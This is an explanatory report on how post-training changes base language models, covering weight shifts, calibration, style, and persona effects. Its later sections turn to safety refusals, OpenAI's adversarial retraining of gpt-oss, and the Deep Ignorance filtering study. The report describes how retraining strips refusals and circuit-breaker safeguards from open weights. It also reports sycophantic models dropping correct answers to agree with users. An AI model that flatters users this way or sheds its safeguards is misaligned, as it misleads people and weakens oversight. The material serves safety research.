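| Layout | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Alibaba's chat format | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples first | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| User-and-assistant description | 7.9 | 0.0 |

A base model only continues text, so testers usually put a few worked examples in the prompt to show what kind of continuation they want. These two models did far better without the examples. Alibaba had included question-and-answer data from its chat models in the pretraining of Qwen2.5-Math, and the researchers suspect that it joined each question to its answer as plain text, much as Ai2 later did with the Tülu 3 data. That would explain the results, but the researchers could not inspect Alibaba's data to confirm it.

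These are 2024 models and the test covers only maths, so the figures shouldn't be applied to newer base models or other subjects. A model that always attempts a maths problem might still continue a political question as if it were a newspaper article. But the results show that two checkpoints labelled "base" can behave very differently, and that a poor layout can reduce a capable model's score to zero. Anyone comparing a base and an instruct checkpoint on the same questions therefore has to try several layouts on the base before concluding that it can't or won't answer.

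Most experiments that applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model had used models whose developers kept the earlier training data private. If the model improved, nobody could tell whether reinforcement learning had taught it something new or had only brought out what it had already practised. With this problem in mind, Ai2 trained a branch of Olmo 3 with reinforcement learning straight from the base checkpoint, after removing any questions that overlapped with the model's pretraining or mid-training data.

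### Instructions added on purpose and chatbot text from the web

A base model can pick up an assistant's manner without its developer intending it. People have been posting conversations with chatbots since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and websites publish a great deal of chatbot-written text. This text ends up in web-crawled training data unless the developer filters it out. Prelude's training data runs to the end of 2025, so it could include three years of such text. In principle, a model could learn from it to open a reply with "as an AI language model", or to apologise and decline, even if the training data contained no instruction data.

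Both causes can produce the same output. When the small Qwen2.5 base model in the course notebook produced an apology with the phrase "as an AI language model", the phrase might have come from Alibaba's own chat data or from the web, and there is no way to tell which without the training data. Synthetic text like DatologyAI's makes the two causes even harder to separate. Developers add it deliberately to improve the model's knowledge, not to teach it to converse, but it may still have some of the style of the model that generated it.

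Staged releases make it possible to partly separate the effects of pretraining data from those of mid-training instructions. If an Olmo 3 checkpoint from before mid-training already produces chatbot-like text, the mid-training instructions can't be the reason, and the next step is to search the pretraining data for similar passages. If the behaviour appears only after mid-training, the instructions are the likelier cause, though the thinking traces and synthetic questions added at the same stage could also be responsible.

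A controlled experiment would be more convincing. To choose its training data, Ai2 already trains one copy of a model on 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion of web text, trains another on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, and compares their benchmark scores. Researchers could use the same procedure to measure how often each copy refuses or calls itself an AI. This became cheaper on 30 November 2026, when Ai2 released Olmicro, five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters with checkpoints from throughout training, partly so that researchers can branch off at any point and try different data. However, models this small may not behave like large ones.

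### Can a base be recovered from a tuned release?

If a developer withholds the base model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, others can try to work backwards from the tuned model. In August 2025 Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and researcher at Meta, published a version of gpt-oss-20b that behaves much like a base model.

Morris's version is not the checkpoint OpenAI had at the end of pretraining. He claims only to have recovered the base model's distribution, meaning its next-token probabilities, "with some error", as VentureBeat (2025) reported. Many different settings of the weights can nearly reproduce those probabilities, and the published weights don't show which setting OpenAI started from. Morris found that his version sometimes still acted like a polite chatbot when he laid out the prompt as a conversation. Only OpenAI can check whether that behavior is left over from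 its post-training or was already in the original base model.

The model can help researchers study what a tuned model still remembers, but it can't replace the original base model in a before-and-after comparison. Any difference between it and gpt-oss-20b would reflect Morris's training as well as OpenAI's. An approximation that works well on ordinary web text could also be poor on the rare or sensitive subjects where refusals matter.

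### What a model card needs to state

For a comparison of base and instruct checkpoints to mean much, the base model's card should say how many tokens the model had been trained on when the developer saved it, which data phases it had gone through, and whether the learning rate had already fallen. The card should also name the instruct checkpoint that the developer trained from this base model, since the two might otherwise come from different branches of the run.

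The card then needs to describe any instructions, conversations and thinking traces in every earlier stage, including context extension, with their amounts and layout. Stating "no instruction tuning" isn't enough, because the same material could still have been in the mid-training mix. If the data includes synthetic text, the card should name the models that wrote it and state whether the developer removed their refusals. It should also cover chatbot text from the web, though a developer who didn't filter that text can simply say so.

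An earlier checkpoint is not always a better baseline. Comparing Trinity-Large-Preview with TrueBase includes the effects of 7 trillion more tokens of ordinary training, while comparing it with Base misses whatever the model had already learned from FLAN. A reader who relied on the model card would not know that Base had been trained on FLAN.

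## What does tuning change in a model's weights and answers?

A base checkpoint and its instruct version normally hold the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so anyone who has both can subtract one from the other to see how far post-training moved each weight, without running either model. Comparing their answers is harder because the two often need different prompts.

### How far the weights move

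A model's weights sit in matrices, which are grids of numbers. The usual measure of a matrix's size is the Frobenius norm: square every entry, add up the squares and take the square root. The Frobenius ratio divides the size of the change by the size of the original weights:

ε = ‖W_instruct − W_base‖ / ‖W_base‖.

Suppose a matrix has only two non-zero weights, 3 and 4. Its norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. If tuning moves them to 3.04 and 3.97, the changes are 0.04 and −0.03, and the norm of the change is √(0.0016 + 0.0009) = 0.05. The relative change is 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, or one per cent.

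Researchers often also report cosine similarity, which treats each matrix as one long list of numbers and compares the directions of the two lists. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. In the example it is 0.99995. Small changes to the weights barely lower it. If the change is at right angles to the original weights, the cosine is about 1 − ε²/2, so even a ten per cent change leaves it at 0.995.

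Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, computed both measures for eight pairs of models, averaging over the matrices in each block (one of the repeated units that a language model consists of):

| Model | Cosine similarity | Mean Frobenius ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Above 0.999 | 0.006 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Above 0.999 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Above 0.999 | 0.015 |
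| Llama-3.1-8B | Above 0.999 | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.998 | 0.045 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.998 to 0.999 | 0.049 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.991 to 0.995 | 0.110 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.990 to 0.995 | 0.156 |

The cosines are all similar, but post-training changed the smallest Llama's weights 26 times as much as Mistral's, as measured by the Frobenius ratio. The changes are also spread throughout the model. Post-training left only two small weight arrays unchanged out of 339 in Qwen2.5-7B, and none out of 291 in Llama-3.1-8B.

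Wang links the large ratios in Llama 3.2 to heavier use of RLHF, and the small ratio in Mistral to tuning that was mostly supervised. That may be right, but the families also differ in architecture, size and data, and eight pairs are too few to separate these causes.

Further pretraining moves the weights much more than post-training does. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by further pretraining the Qwen2.5-7B base on a large, code-heavy corpus and then fine-tuning it. Its cosine similarity with the base is only about 0.64. The coding and maths models that Wang tested had cosines from 0.53 to 0.75 and ratios above 0.3.

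Wang also blended base and instruct weights in varying proportions and measured each blend's loss on Wikipedia text. In four of the pairs, the loss changed smoothly with the proportions and was lowest for the pure base model, at 0.04 to 0.09 below the instruct model's. Since the loss is the average of −log p, the instruct models gave correct tokens a probability about 4 to 9% lower on average. Post-training had made them slightly worse at the task they were pretrained for. Llama-3.2-1B did not blend smoothly, and changing its last block alone raised the loss by up to 2.76.

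### Why a small change in weights can change behaviour

The distance between two models' weights is a poor guide to how differently they behave. Wang showed this by shuffling the neurons in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B and rewiring their connections to match. The block's outputs stayed the same except for rounding error, but the cosine similarity between the shuffled neurons' weights and those of the instruct version fell from about 1 to 0.002.

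Small changes to a model's weights can change its answers a lot. A model scores each possible next token by adding up thousands of small products, and the token's probability depends on how its score compares with the others. Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 27% and the first word of a helpful answer 73%. If the refusal's score is a sum of 4,096 products and tuning adds 0.0005 to each, the score rises by about 2 and the refusal's probability rises to 74%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.03. Changes from training add up because each update moves all the weights in the direction that makes the wanted answer more likely. Once the model has written the opening of a refusal, it tends to write the rest, since it is continuing its own text.

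Ordinary benchmarks can miss changes made by tuning. Wang found a correlation of 0.82 between the Frobenius ratios and each pair's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Mistral and the two larger Qwen models gained nothing or lost up to two points, while Gemma-2-2B and the two Llama 3.2 models gained five to nine. Mistral's instruct version still behaves very differently from its base, in ways MMLU doesn't measure.

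In another experiment, Wang saved memory by having the base and instruct versions share one copy of their most similar blocks, while each kept its own input and output layers. In five of the eight pairs, the model using the shared blocks kept at least 94% of its normal score on each of four multiple-choice tests. Those tests mostly measure knowledge that both checkpoints have. A model could score well on them after losing its refusals or its ability to hold a conversation, so the result doesn't show that the differences between those blocks were unimportant.

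### The same components before and after tuning

Subtracting a base model's weights from those of its instruct version gives the size of the changes but not what they do. Some researchers therefore locate the parts of the instruct model that produce a behaviour, then look for the same parts in the base.

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model abandons a correct answer because the user has stated a wrong one. They added a line naming a wrong option, such as "I believe the answer is (B)", to four-option science questions. For 32.8% of the questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reliably answered correctly on its own, at least one wrong opinion changed its answer.

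To find the parts responsible, the researchers ran the model on each question with and without the opinion. They then copied the output of a single attention head from the run without the opinion into the run with it. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the model's preference moved back towards the correct answer, that head had been carrying the user's influence. The score is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the original preference returns completely.

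They found two groups of heads. "Opinion heads", in the first half of the network, pass on which answer the user favours. "Answer retrieval heads", in the second half, retrieve the answer the model will give. On questions where the model had always agreed with the user, copying over just the four strongest opinion heads cut the rate of agreement from 100% to 13.5%.

The researchers then repeated the experiment on the Llama-3.1-8B base. Both groups were already there:

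| | Opinion heads | Answer retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads shared by base and instruct | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects between checkpoints | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Instruct model's top ten, average effect in the instruct model | 0.116 | About 0.12 |
| Same heads, average effect in the base | 0.051 | About 0.12 |

Post-training therefore barely changed the heads that retrieve answers but more than doubled the effect of the strongest opinion heads. This increase is unlikely to come from picking heads that were strong in the instruct model, because the answer heads were picked in a similar way and did not look weaker in the base model. A difference in format is harder to rule out. The researchers gave both checkpoints the same wording, but only the instruct model had the chat template, so some of the extra strength may come from the opinion appearing inside a user's turn. They also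 made this comparison for only one pair of models.

Researchers have also traced self-repair back to base models. When they delete a component to see what it does, other components sometimes appear to compensate for its loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examined this in four instruct models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families as they judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

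Ahmad and colleagues did not simply delete these neurons. They turned the neurons' true-or-false signal down in steps and measured how much each of 81 other components contributed at each step. For 68 of them the contribution E fitted a straight line,

E = a + γλ,

where λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is absent and −1 when it is reversed. In 52 cases γ was negative, which means that the component normally offsets part of the signal and offsets less as the signal weakens. Deleting the main neurons makes such a component look as if it had stepped in to help, when it is only responding to its input as it always does. The researchers report the same response in the base checkpoints, so this balance between components predates post-training.

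### Confidence and calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure of how far it falls short is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

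ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Suppose 100 answers are split into two bins by confidence. The first bin has 60 answers with an average confidence of 90%, and 45 are right, so accuracy is 75% and the gap is 15 points. The second has 40 answers with an average confidence of 60%, and 26 are right, so accuracy is 65% and the gap is 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

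Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, measured the ECE of three pairs on three multiple-choice tests, using ten bins. They took confidence in two ways: from the probability the model gave its chosen answer, and from a follow-up prompt asking for a numerical probability that the choice was right. Each cell gives the base figure first and then the instruct figure, in per cent:

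| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE from probabilities | Stated confidence | ECE from stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.6 → 81.6 | 6.9 → 11.3 | 49.6 → 60.4 | 35.3 → 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.8 → 71.7 | 4.4 → 21.3 | 59.8 → 68.7 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 85.2 → 82.5 | 1.6 → 12.7 | 27.4 → 39.0 | 59.1 → 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.1 → 83.4 | 8.4 → 10.2 | 76.6 → 93.8 | 10.8 → 11.9 |
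| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.6 → 59.7 | 1.2 → 22.3 | 84.9 → 91.5 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.4 → 69.2 | 5.1 → 15.2 | 47.9 → 92.2 | 24.9 → 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 8.0 → 8.5 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 16.6 → 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 7.7 → 11.5 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 24.0 → 15.9 |

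Calibration measured by probabilities got worse in all nine cases. On MMLU, calibration error rose from barely one point for the Mistral base model to 22 points for its instruct version, although the two were equally accurate.

The error in stated confidence fell in six of the nine cases. But the instruct version of Llama's stated confidence averages about 91% on all three tests, while its accuracy ranges from 68 to 82%, so its error is small on the easy test and large on the hard one. The error on ARC-Easy fell steeply, from 33.0 to 8.5, because the base version's stated confidence was 49% although it answered 82% of the questions correctly. The base version was not trained to report its confidence, so 49% may be little more than a plausible number to complete the sentence.

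### Word variety and writing style

Proskurina and colleagues also had each model write five explanations for each answer. They measured how much the five explanations overlapped and what share of their two-word sequences were distinct.

Explanations of the same answer became more alike after tuning in all nine cases. On ARC-Easy, Mistral's score for how much its explanations differed fell from 0.813 to 0.626. The share of distinct word pairs fell in six cases and rose in three. The researchers then looked only at CommonsenseQA questions where both checkpoints chose the same answer, and cut the explanations to equal length. Each instruct model's five explanations were still more alike than its base model's, but the share of distinct word pairs rose by about 0.05 in Mistral and Llama and stayed level in Qwen. Tuning therefore doesn't necessarily make a single answer more repetitive, but it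 does make repeated attempts more alike. As a result, five samples from an instruct model provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

Tuning can also concentrate a model's vocabulary on certain subjects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, asked Qwen3-1.7B twenty questions such as "what fascinates you?", 100 times each. Words including "consciousness", "existence" and "meaning" each appeared in 25 to 35% of the instruct model's answers, but almost never when the prompt was about recipes or car repair. In the base model's answers, the same words stayed below a noise level of about 9%. The pattern differed in instruct models from other families. Gemma's answers repeatedly compared the model with humans and disclaimed feelings, while Llama's tended toward encyclopedic science.

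Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) studied writing style more broadly in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They gave models the first 500 words of a human text and compared the continuation with what the human had written next. They scored 67 features of grammar and vocabulary and combined them into six dimensions, such as how narrative a text is or how much it relies on its immediate situation. On each dimension, they divided a model's average shift from the human text by the normal variation between two halves of one human text.

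The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human style of all the models tested in English. Its average shift was comparable to the difference between two halves of a human text. The instruct version failed completely on some texts, and its continuations of those texts all had nearly the same scores on two of the style dimensions. Most models moved towards an informational style and away from a personal one. OpenAI's davinci-002, an older base model, did very well on reliance on the situation, a dimension that nearly every other model had trouble with.

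The comparison isn't quite even, because only the instruct models were given a system prompt. They tended to treat the passage as a task and would summarise it, rate it or answer questions in it, so the researchers told them to write at least five thousand words in the same style. A system prompt can change style a great deal. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote quite differently when the researchers replaced their short prompt with ChatGPT's long one. In Czech, neither the base nor the instruct version of Llama produced usable text, so the researchers compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's completion and chat modes instead. Overall, the two modes differed from human style by about the same amount, but the completion mode was not a true base model, since it had also been through RLHF.

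### Knowledge of populations and differences between groups

Some studies found that tuning changed little. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested how accurately models estimate how common things are in the American population, such as the share of people in a given group who have ever used marijuana. They compared the probabilities a model gave to "yes" and "no" with figures from government surveys. If a model gave "yes" a probability of 0.01 and "no" 0.03, they counted that as an estimate of 25%. A score of 100 means the estimates are statistically indistinguishable from the survey, and a score of 0 means they are no better than a crude guess.

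On 94 tasks, tuning made no substantial difference in five pairs of base and instruct models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 at 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek 7B. On average, the instruct versions did as well as their bases or slightly better, though scores on some tasks rose from zero and a few fell in Gemma and DeepSeek. All the models did poorly, with the best averaging 17 out of 100. Scores can't go below zero, so two checkpoints that are wrong in different ways can both score zero. The researchers could not include the base version of Phi-4, which they say Microsoft withheld over safety concerns.

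Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, had models answer as members of different social groups in America and checked whether the answers correctly showed which of two groups was more likely to agree with a statement. Two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction of the difference 95% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Base checkpoints matched the human direction 54 to 70% of the time and tuned ones 57 to 70%. Of the seven pairs of base and tuned checkpoints, only Llama-3.1 showed a statistically significant change, which was an improvement.

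Tuning did change how strongly the models reacted to a persona. In a separate experiment with 57 attributes, such as age or appetite for risk, the average reaction after tuning ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times the base model's. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened reactions in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but differences by gender shrank in all three tasks. In these models, supervised fine-tuning changed the pattern of reactions, while DPO mostly strengthened or weakened them by a similar factor. Multiplying every reaction by one number described the DPO step fairly well, leaving 22 to 31% of the error that comes from assuming no change, but it left 63 to 97% for supervised fine-tuning.

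In six of eight comparisons, the checkpoint that reacted more strongly matched human survey answers worse, and it was always the tuned one. Most of the problem was overconfidence. Zhou and colleagues divided each checkpoint's scores by a single number fitted to human answers, which makes extreme probabilities milder without changing their order. Before this correction, choosing the more reactive checkpoint added as much as 1.41 to the loss, in Qwen2.5. Afterward, it added 0.005 or less in all eight comparisons. The correction can't fix a model that has the groups in the wrong order.

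### Different prompts for base and instruct checkpoints

Several of these comparisons are weakened because the researchers changed the prompt along with the checkpoint. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which compares errors before and after post-training, has the same problem. Its base models get a plain-text prompt with two solved examples, on who wrote *1984* and what the capital of France is, followed by the new question. Its instruct models get the question without examples, inside their own chat template, and Qwen also gets a system message describing it as a helpful assistant. Any difference in the answers could come from the training, the examples, the chat template or the system message.

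Giving both checkpoints the chat template doesn't always solve this. Qwen3-1.7B-Base cannot parse the template's tokens, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had to give the base plain prompts and the instruct model formatted ones. They acknowledge that their result is consistent with tuning amplifying habits the base already has, but doesn't establish it. The larger Qwen3-8B follows the template correctly even as a base, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), so two bases from the same family may not handle it equally well. The same paper reports that Llama-3.1-8B followed the template only after extra training of its output layer.

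Using plain prompts for both checkpoints can also be unfair. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) had models answer questions from retrieved documents. Under one set of instructions, the instruct version of Llama 3 produced random text without its template when the prompt held fewer than four documents. The paper still found instruct models more accurate without their template than with it. With the template, they gave long, chatty replies even though the instructions asked for short ones.

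Where possible, a fair comparison separates the effects of prompt format and training. The researcher asks the same questions of the base model with a plain prompt, the instruct model with the same plain prompt, and the instruct model with its chat template. If the refusal rates were 2%, 10% and 40%, the usual comparison, between the first and the last, would give a difference of 38 points. Only 8 of those points appear when the format is held constant. The other 30 appear only when the chat markers are present, though post-training gave the markers that effect. If the base model can handle the template, a fourth run using both shows whether the markers have any effect before tuning.

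Prompts used to compare base and instruct models also need careful wording. Chen and colleagues decided that "I believe the answer is (B)" was unsuitable for a base model because it relies on the convention that "I" is the user and "you" is the model. They replaced it with "The answer is (B)" and retested the instruct model with the same wording. In their persona experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave both checkpoints the same text-completion prompt with four balanced examples, then checked the main results in chat format.

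Worked examples in the prompt can also bias the result, particularly on refusals. If every example shows a question being answered, the base model will probably answer the next one too, and it will appear to refuse less often than it would without examples. Researchers also need to count gibberish and off-topic text separately, because neither is a refusal.

### Does tuning add abilities?

Many researchers think of post-training as selecting good answers that the base model can already produce and making them more likely. The review *Controllable AI* takes roughly this view of supervised fine-tuning.

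Much of the evidence above fits this view. Tuning changes the weights little, the opinion heads and counterweights exist before tuning, and knowledge of populations hardly changes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on choosing "a" or "an" before a noun they had yet to write. From 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the base models were consistently better than the tuned ones at choosing "an" where it was needed.

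Another task in the same work gave a result that fits the selection view less well. The models had to choose "is" or "are" before a number that they had to work out, and only the instruct models learned to choose "is" reliably. The base models could do the arithmetic, since they gave the right number even when the researchers supplied the wrong verb, but they did not use it in time to pick the verb. Whether tuning added an ability here depends on whether connecting two existing skills counts as a new one, which it does for someone using the model.

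The designs of these studies also limit what we can conclude from them. Seven of ten opinion heads were found in the base, but the other three were not among its strongest. Zhou and colleagues predict a tuned model's reaction by multiplying the base's, which they note cannot capture a reaction the base doesn't have. The pairs in Wang's comparison all date from 2024 and include no reasoning models, so the comparison provides little evidence about long reinforcement learning on maths or code.

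With reinforcement learning, a lot turns on what it means for a base to "have" an ability. A language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so in the loosest sense it can already write any proof. Researchers get round this by allowing a fixed number of attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

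1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, a base model that solved each problem in a set 5% of the time would score 5% with one attempt per problem and 99.4% with 100. If reinforcement learning produced a model that always solved 70% of the problems and never solved the rest, it would score 70% in both cases. The tuned model would be far more useful, but the base model could solve more of the problems with enough attempts.

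Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). On maths, coding and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when both had few attempts, but the base models solved more when both had many. Distillation from a stronger model did expand the range of problems a model could solve, so even on this evidence the selection view doesn't hold for all post-training.

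Longer training gave a different result. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It then solved some problems that the starting model had failed no matter how many attempts it got, which is hard to describe as selection. However, DeepSeek had already tuned the starting model on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, so the result shows that reinforcement learning can add to a tuned model, and only indirectly that it can add to a pretrained one.

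Longer training may matter because reinforcement learning can only reward successes that the model produces. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It can do each step, but it will complete all ten only about once in ten billion attempts, so no realistic amount of practice on the full task would give it a success to learn from. If it first practises on shorter tasks until it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete all ten about 35% of the time.

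Ai2 trained one branch of Olmo 3 with reinforcement learning straight from the base checkpoint, and that branch would make a better test than either of these. Researchers could give the base and the trained model the same large number of attempts at each problem, then search the published pretraining and mid-training data for any problem that only the trained model solves.

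## Which subjects other than politics do safety-tuned releases refuse?

Developers mostly train safety-tuned releases to refuse the same things: help with weapons (especially biological and chemical ones), hacking and other crimes. The refusals usually also cover sexual content, especially anything involving children, as well as self-harm, hate, threats and private data. Some developers also train their releases not to reproduce long passages of copyrighted text.

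OpenAI tested gpt-oss on a list of this kind, using long conversations meant to resemble those of real users. A grading model read the answers and marked those that were unsafe under OpenAI's policy. The table gives the percentage that were not unsafe, for some of the categories:

| Category | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit advice, non-violent | 69.2 | 65.6 |
| Illicit advice, violent | 81.7 | 74.4 |
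| Threatening harassment | 83.2 | 81.9 |
| Personal data | 88.8 | 92.1 |
| Self-harm instructions | 91.0 | 89.9 |
| Illicit sexual content | 91.9 | 85.2 |
| Extremism | 93.2 | 95.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 96.7 | 86.6 |

For non-violent illicit advice, gpt-oss-120b scored 69.2% on this set of prompts and 100% on an older, easier set. A developer's choice of test can therefore make the same model look almost perfectly safe or much less safe.

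These scores measure the share of responses judged safe, which includes more than refusals. A vague or useless answer counts as safe, and so does a kind reply that points a suicidal user towards help, which is better than a bare refusal. A model that refused every request would score 100%.

Neither of OpenAI's test sets has a category for copyright. The text of a novel isn't dangerous, but a model may have memorised it and print it on request. gpt-oss may still treat copyrighted text differently from other text, since researchers have found an internal feature related to copyright in gpt-oss-20b.

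### Removing data and training refusals

OpenAI used filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from gpt-oss's pretraining data. It also trained the model to refuse some requests, using a method called deliberative alignment.

OpenAI's card doesn't explain the method in detail, but Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the American company applied it to Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. A model receives the written safety policy and a request, then writes several answers with its reasoning. A judge model discards any that comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Another model rewrites the remaining reasoning so it no longer sounds like a recital of the policy. The developer then trains on the requests, reasoning and answers without the policy, so the trained model has to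 apply the principles without seeing them.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, the judge rewards refusing or redirecting harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Reflection AI used five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Safety made up only 1.6% of the fine-tuning examples and 5% of the reinforcement learning mix for the "teacher" model that supplied Beam's safety behaviour.

Unlike refusal training, filtering the pretraining data also protects the base checkpoint. This weakens the safety argument for withholding a base checkpoint, as Microsoft did with Phi-4.

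### How dangerous could gpt-oss become?

People with the weights can train refusals away, so a refusal test is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with the model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI therefore retrained it for harm in biology and hacking, assuming an attacker with expertise, specialist data and a great deal of computing power. It kept the resulting models private.

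OpenAI first assessed whether either model reached "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on risks of severe harm, and concluded that neither did. The hacking model performed about as well as OpenAI's o3, which was below the High threshold.

The biology results were more mixed. On a test of finding the mistake in a published laboratory procedure, every model scored below 42%, the median score of nineteen scientists with PhDs. But on multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, every model scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. None scored above the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

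OpenAI also considered whether the release would make open-weight models in general more dangerous. It judged this unlikely, because on most tests some existing open model came close to the retrained gpt-oss. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that OpenAI hired as an outside assessor, found the retrained model generally better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 but less reliable than o3. OpenAI then ran its own comparison and found that two newer Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, had caught up with the retrained model.

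If anything, that comparison overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss, since OpenAI had retrained it for harm but had not done the same to the rival models. But if a developer may release a model because others of similar ability are already out, the next developer can use the same argument for a slightly stronger one, and open models can become much more dangerous without any single release counting as a significant step. OpenAI made the final judgement itself, although outside organisations, including SecureBio, supplied or helped to write several of the biology tests. It also asked three outside reviewers for advice on its retraining method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations.

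The effect of the pretraining filter is also unclear, because OpenAI doesn't report how much text it removed or how the model would have performed without the filter. A later test suggests that gpt-oss still retains a good deal of knowledge about the field. Reflection AI gave 13 open models, including gpt-oss-120b, 100 questions on practical laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. All of them scored at least 48.3%, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts, who answered only questions in their own areas. OpenAI may have aimed its filter at a narrower set of texts than those questions cover.

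### What Deep Ignorance found about filtering

Measuring a filter's effect requires two models that differ only in whether their developer used it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance*. Each has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

Their filter began with a list of technical terms that another model had drawn up from about 24,000 biology papers. The filter flagged any document with at least two of these terms. In the strong version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of those in mid-training. In the weak version, they ran a small classifier on the flagged mid-training documents and removed only those it labeled as covering the dangerous subject, about 5%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

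The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A known flaw of the test is that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

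The filtered models showed no clear loss in other subjects, doing about as well as the unfiltered one on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology. But these models were weak by current standards, and the filters removed a lot of harmless text as well as dangerous text, so a stronger model might lose something that these tests didn't detect.

The gap persisted even after O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still knew much less than the unfiltered one. According to the researchers, people could undo earlier safeguards, which were added after pretraining, within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful subjects. It quickly stopped working when the researchers retrained the model on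 ordinary Wikipedia text, while the filtered models were unaffected. Someone who makes a derivative release for an innocent purpose could therefore remove a safeguard like circuit breaking by accident.

The 10,000 steps of retraining took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a determined attacker could retrain for longer. The researchers think that getting good data would be harder, since the harmless WMDP datasets and tests alone cost more than $200,000 to make.

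Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking helped with this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination the researchers tried held up when a model was both retrained and given the information. This weakness matters more now that models routinely search the web, although a person who can find the dangerous text through a search tool could also read it without the model.

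Filtering also seems to do little about toxic language or a general willingness to help with harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not on tendencies, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. If they are right, filtering works far better against dangerous biology than against hate or harassment. Hacking falls in between, because good programmers need much of the same knowledge.

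The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology in place of real biology. This worked badly and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. They think the false texts may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Follow-ups in 2026

Dangerous knowledge is hard to measure in small models, so later researchers have used medical knowledge as a stand-in. They try to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

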